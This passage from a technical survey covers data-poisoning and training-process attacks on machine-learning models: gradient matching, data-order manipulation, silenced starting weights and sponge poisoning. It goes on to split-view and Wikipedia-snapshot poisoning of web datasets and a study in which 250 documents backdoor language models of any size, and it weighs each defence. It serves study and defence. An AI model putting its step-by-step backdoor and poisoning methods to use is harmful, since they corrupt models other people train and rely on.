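
The most effective countermeasure in Yu and Sakuma's tests was to train a separate network on each source of data. A network trained only on altered images does very badly on a clean test set, so the trainer can identify and discard that source. This worked in every test, but it requires extra training, a trustworthy test set, and knowledge of which images came from which source. The owner may also have altered the images to keep them out of training, and discarding them achieves that.

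Whoever trains the network has an advantage over the images' owners, because a trainer can keep downloaded images until a better countermeasure appears and the owners can't change the noise in those copies. In 2022 Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues criticised such protection against facial recognition for giving "a false sense of security".

### Moving one prediction and moving the average

Attacks on one image seem to need far less data than attacks on overall accuracy. The table compares results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

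| Attack and source | Goal | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (Xu and colleagues) | give one image a chosen wrong label | alter 1% of the whole set | 78.94% of attempts succeed |
| Gradient matching (Lu and colleagues, 2023) | lower overall accuracy | add 3% of the clean set | accuracy falls by 6.01 points |
| Gradient cancelling (Lu and colleagues, 2023) | lower overall accuracy | add 3% of the clean set | accuracy falls by 13.73 points |
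| Parameter matching, up to 8 levels (Yu and Sakuma) | lower overall accuracy | alter 80% of the whole set | accuracy falls by 3.3 points |

The two tests of gradient matching are the closest comparison, since they use the same basic method. A budget of 3% of the clean set is 2.9% of the combined training set, so the attack on overall accuracy poisoned almost three times as large a share of the data. But the results measure different things. Xu and colleagues made a separate set of poisons for each attempt, and counted an attempt as a success only if the image received the chosen wrong label. The 78.94% is therefore the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of test images that one poisoned network misclassified.

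Counting errors reverses the comparison. A loss of 6.01 points means about 600 extra mistakes on 10,000 test images, from at most 1,500 poisons. The attack on one image used 500 poisons to cause 0.79 of a mistake on average. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible therefore gets at least 250 times as many per poison by attacking overall accuracy. But a six-point fall in accuracy will usually not make the network misclassify a particular image the attacker has chosen, and even when it does, the network may not choose the label the attacker wants.

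The limits on what the attacker may change also matter. Gradient cancelling could use pixel values outside the normal range, whereas the attacks on single images could make only small changes. Under the same limit of 8 levels, gradient matching altered 1% of the training set and gave single images the chosen label 45% of the time on ResNet-18 in Geiping and colleagues' benchmark run, while parameter matching altered 80% of the set and lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. The experiments differ in other ways, but the difference in how much data was altered is very large.

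For deep image classifiers, the evidence therefore supports the claim that changing one chosen prediction is usually easier than lowering average accuracy. The claim doesn't hold for every image, since the attack fails for some images on most of the networks trained, and it doesn't extend to every kind of model. Poisons equal to 3% of the clean set raised error by 17 points for a linear classifier on IMDB and by 23 points for logistic regression on MNIST.

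An attacker can also target more than a single image but less than the whole test set. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks on a subpopulation, which lower accuracy for one group of inputs and preserve it for the rest. Koh and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from one website. The attacker can pursue any of these goals by changing which validation examples count in the objective.

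## Experiments on a corrupted training process: data order, starting weights and code

The attacks described so far alter the training data, where a defender can look for them. An attacker who controls part of the training process can attack without changing any example or label. Researchers have tested this kind of logic corruption by altering the order of the data, the starting weights and the rule that updates the weights. It can plant a backdoor, but most of the experiments aimed to lower accuracy, lengthen training or make the finished model need more resources to run.

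### Why the order of the data matters

Stochastic gradient descent computes each batch's gradient at the weights that the earlier batches produced. Changing the order of the batches therefore changes the gradients, even when their contents stay the same.

A model with one parameter θ and two batches, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², shows the effect. The first batch pulls θ towards 1 and the second pulls it towards −1. Training starts at θ = 0, where the average loss is lowest, and uses a learning rate of 0.5.

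If the batch that pulls θ towards 1 comes first, the gradient at θ = 0 is −1, and the step moves θ to 0.5. The other batch's gradient at 0.5 is 1.5, so the next step moves θ down by 0.75, to −0.25. In the opposite order, θ ends at +0.25. In both orders, the later batch has the larger effect, and the pass moves the model away from its best value.

The same thing happens with any number of batches. Let g be a batch's gradient and H its matrix of second derivatives, both taken at the starting weights. After one epoch of N batches,

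θ(end) = θ(start) − η × (g₁ + … + g_N) + η² × (sum of H_j g_k over all pairs where batch k comes before batch j) + terms in η³ and higher powers.

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because it multiplies the earlier batch's gradient by the later batch's second derivatives. In the example, the two gradients at 0 cancel, so only the second sum remains. Since H is 1 for both batches, this sum is 0.25 times the gradient of whichever batch came first, so it equals either −0.25 or +0.25.

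Because the term contains η², cutting the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the shift after one pass from 0.25 to 0.0025. But the shifts build up if every epoch repeats the same order. When the batch that pulls towards 1 always comes first, θ settles at about −0.33 with a learning rate of 0.5 and −0.026 with 0.05. If the order is random, shifts in opposite directions tend to cancel.

Shumailov and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they fitted a straight line to data. With the points sorted by error and one point used per step, the line's two parameters oscillated around their best values without reaching them. Increasing the learning rate tenfold made one parameter's oscillations much bigger. Using four points per step damped the oscillations enough for training to succeed.

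### Reordering batches and rearranging their contents

Computing the order that maximises the second-order term would take a lot of computation for a deep network. Shumailov and colleagues' attacker ranks the data by loss instead, since examples with large losses usually have large gradients. During the first epoch, the attacker only records the data and trains a surrogate model. After that, the attacker orders the data by the surrogate's loss, either rising, falling or alternating between high and low.

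The attacker can reorder whole batches without changing their contents, or move individual items between batches. Each item still appears once per epoch. The table gives test accuracy for batches of 32, with the range over the four orderings. AG News is a collection of news articles labelled by topic.

| Dataset | No attack | Whole batches reordered, recorded data | Whole batches reordered, data resampled each epoch | Items rearranged, recorded data |
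|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 89.4–90.3% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 72.4–74.9% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 90.1–91.0% | 56.5–89.2% |

Rearranging items did by far the most damage. The CIFAR-10 figures understate the damage because the table gives each network's best result, which came from the first epoch, before the attack began. In almost all later epochs, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

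Shumailov and colleagues' theory explains why whole batches are harder to exploit. For a model with one parameter and gradients that follow a bell curve, they proved that sorting is certain to enlarge the order-dependent term if

σ/μ ≥ √π × (M/m − 1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients, and M and m are the largest and smallest second derivatives. If M is 1.5 times m, σ must be at least 0.89 times μ. Averaging 32 random examples into a batch leaves μ unchanged but divides σ by about 5.7, so the condition is much harder to meet.

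The 12-point drop in accuracy from reordering whole CIFAR-10 batches may come mainly from repeating the same images rather than from the order of the batches. Trainers usually crop and rotate each image differently in every epoch, but this attacker recorded the versions used in the first epoch and kept replaying them. When the attack used resampled data, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by less than two points at every batch size. With the recorded data, accuracy on the training set rose from 95.5% to over 99% while test accuracy fell, as expected if the network was memorising a fixed set of images. AG News training involves no cropping or rotation, and reordering its batches had almost no effect. A run that replayed the recorded batches in random order would separate the two causes, but Shumailov and colleagues' tables don't include one.

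The training settings probably also helped the attacker. For CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the default. They note that the attacks need a sufficiently high learning rate, which fits the η² in the formula. The accuracies come from individual runs and typically vary by 1 to 3 points for images and up to 15 for text.

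A short attack can have lasting effects. In another experiment, the attacker controlled the data order only in the tenth epoch, and the order was random in every other epoch. Presenting whole batches from low to high loss left the network three points less accurate at epoch 100. The most harmful order filled each batch with images from a single class, and its effects lasted for more than 90 epochs. Training ended at epoch 100, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would have recovered with more training. A dataset stored class by class and read without shuffling would produce the same batches by accident.

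### A backdoor without marked training images

Order can also plant a backdoor. The network's weights respond only to a batch's combined gradient, and very different batches can have similar gradients. The attacker first computes the gradient of a batch of trigger-marked images with the wrong label, but never gives that batch to the network. Instead, the attacker looks for genuine, correctly labelled images X that minimise

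‖(gradient of the marked batch) − (gradient of X)‖².

Gradient matching uses the same principle, but it alters the images to make the gradients more similar, while the attacker here only selects images. Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random batches each time and kept the closest match.

The experiments tested the attack on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. The two triggers were a flag-like pattern over the whole image and nine white lines across the top. The table shows how often the network gave the attacker's label to test images with a trigger, with the standard deviation over target classes.

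| Trigger and attacker | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, white-box | 91.0% ± 13.0 | 77.1% ± 17.0 | 69.5% ± 20.7 |
| Flag, black-box | 56.3% ± 19.6 | 48.8% ± 23.3 | 68.1% ± 18.6 |
| White lines, white-box | 33.9% ± 7.4 | 25.0% ± 3.8 | 21.8% ± 4.5 |
| White lines, black-box | 17.6% ± 3.7 | 16.6% ± 4.8 | 16.2% ± 4.0 |
| No attack | 10.9% ± 1.5 | 9.8% ± 1.3 | 10.0% ± 2.3 |

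Clean accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal training, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor. The attack was much less reliable than a backdoor planted with marked images, which worked more than 99% of the time in the same experiment. Success varied widely between target classes, and the white lines barely worked for the black-box attacker. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attack controls the network's answer mainly when the input is far from anything in the training data. This may explain why the flag, which changes the whole image, worked better than the lines.

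The same method can target one unmarked image. After ten epochs of ordinary training, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 gave a randomly chosen image the attacker's label within three to five selected batches. MobileNet needed about ten and VGG16 about 50. The networks lost up to 10% of their accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues report this result for a single image, so there is no success rate to compare with those of gradient matching or bullseye polytope.

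Their theory suggests that an attacker with enough data could imitate any gradient, but only if the genuine gradients vary in every direction. If a model has two parameters and the second component of every genuine gradient is twice the first, the closest match to a gradient of (1, 1) is (0.6, 1.2), however much data the attacker has. VGG16 has millions of parameters and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the gradients can't vary in every direction. The attack therefore relies on approximate matches, which were good enough for the flag but not for the lines.

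### Starting weights that silence a network

Training also depends on the weights it starts from. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit whose input is negative for every training example always outputs zero. Its gradient is zero too, so training can't adjust the weights that feed it, and its output may stay at zero permanently.

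*On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can stop information and gradients from passing through a network by rearranging its random starting weights. Take two inputs, both equal to 1, and a layer of two units with the weights −2, −1, 1 and 2. If the first unit gets both negative weights, its sum is −3 and it outputs 0. The second unit gets the positive weights and outputs 3. The next layer has the same four weights. The attacker puts the positive weights on the connections from the first unit, where they have no effect because its output is 0, and the negative weights on the connections from the second. The sums are −6 and −3, so both units in this layer output 0.

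The rearrangement keeps the same weight values in each layer, so their average and spread look normal. In a layer of 100 weights, the chance of the smaller half all landing in the chosen positions by accident is about 1 in 10²⁹.

A victim would notice a network that learned nothing, so Grosse and colleagues also tested weaker versions. One of them, the soft knockout, concentrates a smaller share of the weights, but it gave the attacker little control on Fashion-MNIST. Networks tended to fail completely when the share was 25%, but at 20% most reached normal accuracy after longer training.

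The other version leaves a chosen number of units active. With four or eight active units, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from over 90% to about 50%, and most of these networks also took longer to reach their best accuracy. The attack failed with 12 active units, which were enough to learn the task normally. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a small convolutional network fell from 65% to about 50%. Grosse and colleagues trained 50 networks with different random seeds for each setting, which makes these results more reliable than those from single runs.

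The rearrangement works for almost any training data, and the victim is likely to look for the fault elsewhere. The loss still falls during training, and trying other learning rates on MNIST raised the best accuracy only from 40% to 55%, compared with 99% without the attack. Grosse and colleagues also read the answers to 115 questions on two programming forums about networks that performed badly. Most suggested checking for a bug, getting more data or trying a different model. The answers to only four questions might have led someone to check the starting weights, and only one of those four networks behaved as it would under this attack.

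The attack is easy to reverse once someone suspects it. Drawing new starting weights with trusted code removes the harmful arrangement, as does shuffling the existing weights within each layer. A trainer could also run a few examples through the new network and count the units that never respond.

### Silent units caused by data

In *Let the Neurons Die* (September 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could silence units without directly changing the victim's weights. Their first attack changes only the order of the training examples. At each step, it tries every remaining candidate and picks the one that leaves the smallest sum of weights in a chosen layer, because lower weights make negative inputs more likely. Choosing 100 examples from a pool of 5,000 takes about 495,000 trials, and each trial repeats the training steps chosen so far.

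They tested this on a fully connected network, using the 60,000 training images of MNIST. With the 100 chosen images placed first, accuracy after five epochs was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training. The effect didn't increase steadily with the number of images: accuracy fell by 0.54 points with 20 images and 0.26 with 50. Each figure comes from a single run, and they didn't compare the results with a different random order, so these differences, all under one point, could be due to chance.

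Their other attacks add synthetic images to the training set, which the victim shuffles. The attacker first damages a private copy of the network, using either the ordering attack or Grosse and colleagues' soft knockout, and then creates images whose gradients resemble those of real training data in the damaged network. The method comes from privacy research, where attackers reconstruct secret training images from gradients.

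Adding 200 such images, all labelled as the same digit, increased the training set by 0.33%. Li and colleagues repeated the test for each of the ten digits. With images based on the ordering attack, accuracy after five epochs was 86–88% for every digit except 9, compared with about 96% for normal training. Images labelled 9 had almost no effect. With images based on the soft knockout, accuracy stayed at around 87% for eight digits. In the fourth epoch the network recovered from the images labelled 9, and in the fifth it largely recovered from those labelled 6. The network also recovered from both attacks when Li and colleagues added 2,000 images, 200 for each digit.

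These numbers suggest that the network fails on particular digits rather than getting worse at all of them. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a network that correctly classifies 96% of the images of nine digits and none of the tenth scores about 86%. The sudden recoveries would also fit this explanation, if the network began to recognise a digit it had been missing. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can't confirm the explanation. If it's correct, testing each digit separately would reveal the problem immediately.

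The experiment doesn't establish that the synthetic images caused the failure. Each condition had only one run, and adding images also changes the order in which the network trains on the rest of the data. A comparison with 200 harmless extra images, repeated over many seeds, would show how often such failures happen without poison. The recovery with ten times as many poisons is hard to explain if more poison simply does more damage. Training lasted only five epochs, so the networks that stayed at 87% might have recovered later.

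### Sponge poisoning

Units that output zero for some inputs save energy on specialised chips that skip multiplications by zero. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed how a dishonest contractor could train a network so that these chips can skip almost nothing. The network's answers stay about as accurate, but each takes more computation.

The attacker minimises

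(prediction loss on all the training data) − λ × (energy measure on the examples the attacker controls),

where λ sets the strength of the attack. The energy measure estimates how many units have a non-zero output. Each output φ contributes φ²/(φ² + σ), with σ a very small number. If σ is 0.0001, an output of 0 contributes nothing, an output of 0.1 contributes 0.99 and an output of 10 contributes almost exactly 1. The attacker gains very little from making outputs larger, so the network can keep them small and still classify well. An earlier measure, based on the size of the outputs, made the active units stronger without activating many more of them. In most tests it failed to raise energy use at all, and sometimes it ruined the network's accuracy.

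The table shows the results when the attacker controlled 15% of the training updates. GTSRB contains German traffic signs and CelebA contains celebrities' faces. Energy use is a percentage of what the chip would need if it skipped nothing.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Energy, clean | Energy, poisoned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 74.9% | 92.2% | 23% |
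| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 88.0% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 89.4% | 30% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 92.9% | 76.7% | 96.7% | 26% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 70.8% | 95.6% | 35% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 78.1% | 67.3% | 97.8% | 46% |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1% | 79.7% | 62.7% | 98.4% | 57% |

Controlling only 5% of the updates worked almost as well. The attack can at most cancel the chip's savings, which for VGG16 on CelebA would be an increase of about 59%, and it came very close to that limit.

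Cinà and colleagues calculated these figures with a chip simulator. They argue that the extra work would also slow the network down, partly because chips slow down when they overheat, but their main results don't include measured delays. The effect also depends on the hardware. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, note that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip zeros automatically, so a poisoned network might use no more resources on them.

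How much the user notices depends on the network's share of the device's power use. If the network uses all of the battery's power, a 57% increase shortens ten hours of use to about 6.4. If it uses a fifth of the power, the battery still lasts about nine hours.

Sponge poisoning is different from a sponge example, an input that makes an untampered model use an unusual amount of energy or time. Ilia Shumailov and several of the same colleagues introduced sponge examples in 2021. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, these inputs often increased the energy use and delay of language models about 30-fold, and one attack slowed a translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image classifiers was much smaller. A later study couldn't reproduce the original results for image classifiers and measured an increase of at most about 3%. An attacker using sponge examples has to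 keep sending them, whereas sponge poisoning changes the model's weights so that every user's ordinary inputs take more energy and time to process.

A consistent rise in energy use across ordinary images also makes the attack easier to notice. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) reports such a rise in a poisoned network that was 94.41% accurate and used 86–89% of the energy it would need without skipping. An attacker can hide the increase behind a trigger, so that only marked inputs take more energy to process. Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor of this kind that worked on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

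A customer could measure energy use before accepting a network, but would need to know what is normal, and the clean networks in the table range from 62.7% to 76.7%. An attacker who knows the customer's limit can also lower λ to stay under it. The best comparison would be with a network of the same design that someone else trained on the same data.

The victim can try to repair the network by training it further with the sign of the energy term reversed. For VGG16 on CelebA, this reduced energy use from 98.4% to 55.5%, lower than in the clean network, and lowered accuracy by one point. For VGG16 on GTSRB, it reduced energy use only from 95.6% to 91.2% and lowered accuracy by almost three points. A proper repair took about as much computing as training a new network, so Cinà and colleagues recommend discarding the poisoned one.

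### Checking where the randomness came from

Shumailov and colleagues compare a corrupted data order with a rigged random number generator in cryptography. They argue that developers should be able to show the source of the randomness used to select their batches, but they didn't build or test a system for this.

One approach would be to compute the whole order from a single random number, called a seed. Anyone could then recompute the order and compare it with the one the network received. The attacker must not choose the seed, because they could try thousands and keep the most harmful. The check also has to happen where the batches enter the network, because a compromised disk or storage manager could change the order before then. The same seed could determine the starting weights, so recomputing them would expose Grosse and colleagues' rearrangement.

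This would not stop sponge poisoning, which works with any data order and any starting weights. Drawing fresh batches in each epoch is good practice, but it doesn't replace the check. It limited the damage when the attacker reordered whole batches, but not when they rearranged the contents of the batches. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under that second attack was still only 11–35%.

### Repeating part of the training elsewhere

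A customer can also have several providers repeat parts of the training and compare the results. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide training into short stages. One provider carries out the whole run, and the customer sends some randomly chosen stages to the other providers. Honest providers should return similar networks, because they start from the same weights and their training differs only in random details. A provider that also trained a backdoor should return a network that differs more from the others.

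Jia and colleagues compare the networks' behaviour rather than their weights, because an attacker can keep a poisoned network's weights close to those of a clean one. They cover up parts of some test images, record how each network's answers change, and use these changes to measure the distance between networks. They then look for the group of distances that vary least, which should belong to the honest providers.

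In the main test, eight providers were honest and eight planted different backdoors. The method identified 99.6% of the hostile providers. Neural Cleanse, which inspects only the finished network, missed half of the backdoored networks when the attacker trained on the marked images at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

The chance of catching an attacker depends on how many stages the customer repeats. Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run had 45 stages, and repeating five of them at two extra providers adds 22% to the training cost. This gives the customer an 11% chance of checking the tampered stage if there is only one, and a 73% chance of checking at least one if there are ten. A backdoor planted in a single stage may fade during later training, which gives the attacker a reason to tamper with more stages.

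The method assumes that enough providers are honest and that the hostile ones don't cooperate or plant the same backdoor. It also can't detect a fault that all the networks share, such as one caused by corruption in the customer's data or starting weights, or by compromised software that every provider installs.

Jia and colleagues tested only backdoors. They argue that an unusual data order would also produce an unusual network, which is plausible but needs its own test. Comparing answers could miss sponge poisoning because the attack hardly changes them, so the customer would have to compare energy use too.

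### Checking software and keeping logs

Altered training code can combine several of these attacks. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious add-on to common training software could interfere with a network during training and make otherwise ineffective backdoors work.

The usual protection is to check a package's digital signature before installing it. This can reveal whether someone replaced or modified the package after its publisher signed it. But Rahaman and colleagues point out that the check doesn't verify what the software does to the network when it runs. A malicious package can carry a valid signature if the publisher is dishonest or an attacker has taken over the publisher's account.

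Logs can help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they often omit the most useful part, the altered data that the network actually trains on. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that trainers rarely store or review the data in this form, and that keeping it would mean saving a new copy of the dataset every epoch. For CIFAR-10 that is about 15 gigabytes per 100 epochs, which is manageable, but for a large image collection it could be very expensive.

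A list of which examples entered each batch is much smaller, at about 200 kilobytes per epoch for CIFAR-10. It would reveal batches sorted by class. It could also expose the clean-data backdoor, because that attack repeats some images and may leave others out. To show changes to the images themselves, the list would also need a digital fingerprint of each batch, and the trainer would need a trusted way to recompute the fingerprints. A compromised data loader could falsify the list, so a separate program has to keep it.

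Li and colleagues suggest auditing the order of the data and monitoring how many units respond during training, but they tested neither. Monitoring units would take little computation and could reveal both hostile starting weights, which leave too many units silent, and sponge poisoning, which leaves too few silent. However, the normal number of silent units varies between networks and datasets, so the trainer would again need a trusted run for comparison.

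## Evidence from systems in use and from web-scale data

In the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poisons into the training data or training process themselves, whereas a real attacker has to find a way to do so. Public reports describe several attempts, but few show that a model changed, and fewer show that anyone was harmed.

### False feedback to filters and scanners

Services that keep learning from their users let outsiders influence the training data directly. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to accept similar mail. Bursztein does not report how much extra spam reached users, so the account does not show what effect the attempts had.

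Vassilev and colleagues also list attacks on Gmail, but they date them to about 2016 and describe attackers sending millions of emails. They may mean an earlier campaign or have the date wrong, and only Bursztein's account is first-hand.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply. He also recommends running each new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it performs well on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content. These checks should catch a large change in the classifier's behavior, but they could miss one that helps only one spammer's messages.

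Attackers also use feedback against legitimate content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in two app stores. Bursztein counts this as data poisoning but doesn't say whether the ratings trained a model or how far the ranking fell.

A case involving malware scanners is harder to interpret. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee's threat researchers discovered it on VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one ransomware file into many variants, which shared 74–98% of their code. Several antivirus vendors began to classify the uploaded variants as part of the original file's ransomware family, although most of the variants wouldn't run.

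The ransomware label was arguably wrong, because a file that can't run can't encrypt anything. But the vendors' models may have recognised the shared code without learning anything from the variants. Comparing the models before and after they trained on the variants would show whether training changed their behaviour. McAfee's researchers observed broken files labelled as ransomware, not a scanner blocking a useful program or missing working ransomware.

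The clearest harm was to Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot rather than a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues call it the first real-world example of poisoning. Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft withdrew it in 2016 after less than 24 hours. The attackers of Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal all relied on the system continuing to learn after its release.

### Corrupted text for AI crawlers

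Large language models learn from pages that automated programs called crawlers collect from the web. Several groups are now trying to corrupt this data. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to sabotage AI models by feeding poisoned training data to crawlers. Its article relies on *The Register*, whose source said that the project's members work for major US AI companies. This is evidence of the members' intent, not of damage to a model.

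Some website owners have the more modest aim, mainly, of making their sites expensive to copy. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?*, from July 2026, describes publishers and online shops that lead crawlers into endless pages of plausible nonsense, which could also degrade a model that trains on it. Simon Wistow, co-founder of the internet company Fastly, reported initial success at some large shops. But higher costs for the crawler's operator don't show that any model got worse, and Digiday calls the practice early and experimental.

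Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* ("How does AI poisoning work?"), from August 2026, concludes that nobody can prove these methods work widely, and notes that AI companies clean their data before training. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but this does not show that the attempts succeed.

Two apparent successes at poisoning AI systems probably involved no training. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers, started in January 2026, that discusses and spreads false text for AI systems to collect. Such misinformation once led an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading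 chatbots repeated the ranking within 24 hours.

The chatbots almost certainly looked the page up when someone asked, because a day is too short for a company to collect a page, train a large model on it and release the result. The false page changed the models' input but not the models themselves, so by the definitions used here this is closer to evasion than to poisoning. Showing an effect on training would require testing whether a later model still repeats the claim with web search switched off.

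### Buying domains that a dataset still lists

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could reliably get examples into a large public dataset. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing or republishing the images would raise cost, privacy and copyright problems. Each user therefore downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images to later downloaders. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different images.

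They found that at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied was available for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, which has about 408 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. The table shows what $1,000 would buy, with minimum estimates in the last two columns.

| Dataset (year) | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 million | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
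| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

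To count the downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images, without serving any poisoned ones. They counted a visitor as a downloader only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and made few unrelated requests. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

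Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker who buys a domain, and so controls its images but not their captions, can poison a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the set) from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, then trained a model to match images with captions. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. In another version, it made a filter for unsafe images flag a harmless one more than 90% of the time. The 60% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from ten classes and one trained model.

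Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC-3M they found one, owned by a domain trader, that returned an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed since its release. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. A small attack would be easy to miss among so many innocent changes.

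The fix is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. The downloader then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets adopted this, and Carlini and colleagues added the check as an option to the tool that made about three quarters of the download requests. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

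Hashes stop this attack completely but also reject images that someone has resized or saved again. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A strict check would discard 62% of the images still available. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match such a fingerprint.

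### Editing an encyclopedia before its snapshot

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its site instead of allowing crawlers to copy the live version, and many language datasets include these snapshots. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a harmful edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

Because the snapshot process went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. An attacker has to edit the article before then, but not so early that editors reverse the change first. About 32% of the edits that editors eventually reversed stayed up for more than an hour. Allowing for both kinds of failure, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get a harmful edit into 6.5% of English articles.

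For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. Carlini and colleagues made no edits but calculated these figures from past records. They assumed that Wikipedia wouldn't block an account or address that made thousands of harmful edits, which it almost certainly would. Such blocks would be less of a problem for an attacker targeting only a few articles, who could try again after each correction.

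Wikipedia could snapshot its articles in random order, so that attackers couldn't predict when a given article would be saved. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the snapshot took 24 hours, a harmful edit would miss it about 90% of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections by trusted editors before release. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the data. Neither measure helps if editors can't recognise an edit as harmful.

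### A fixed share or a fixed number of documents

To judge the risk from an attacker who can poison 0.01% of a dataset, we also need an estimate of how much poisoned data the attack requires. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether that amount grows with the size of the dataset. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

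Most of the experiments concern pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. This text is unlabelled, whereas most poisoning research studies classification with labelled data. The attack is a familiar backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens.

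Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as many tokens. Every version received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

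Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens are hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of all four sizes, and at the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

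The effect differed across model sizes. Charts published by Anthropic show that 250 documents produced an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the four sizes ended much closer together. The extra clean text did not protect the larger models in either case.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had needed the same share in both, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

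Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more examples when they were concentrated in a few batches, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, gradually weakened the backdoor.

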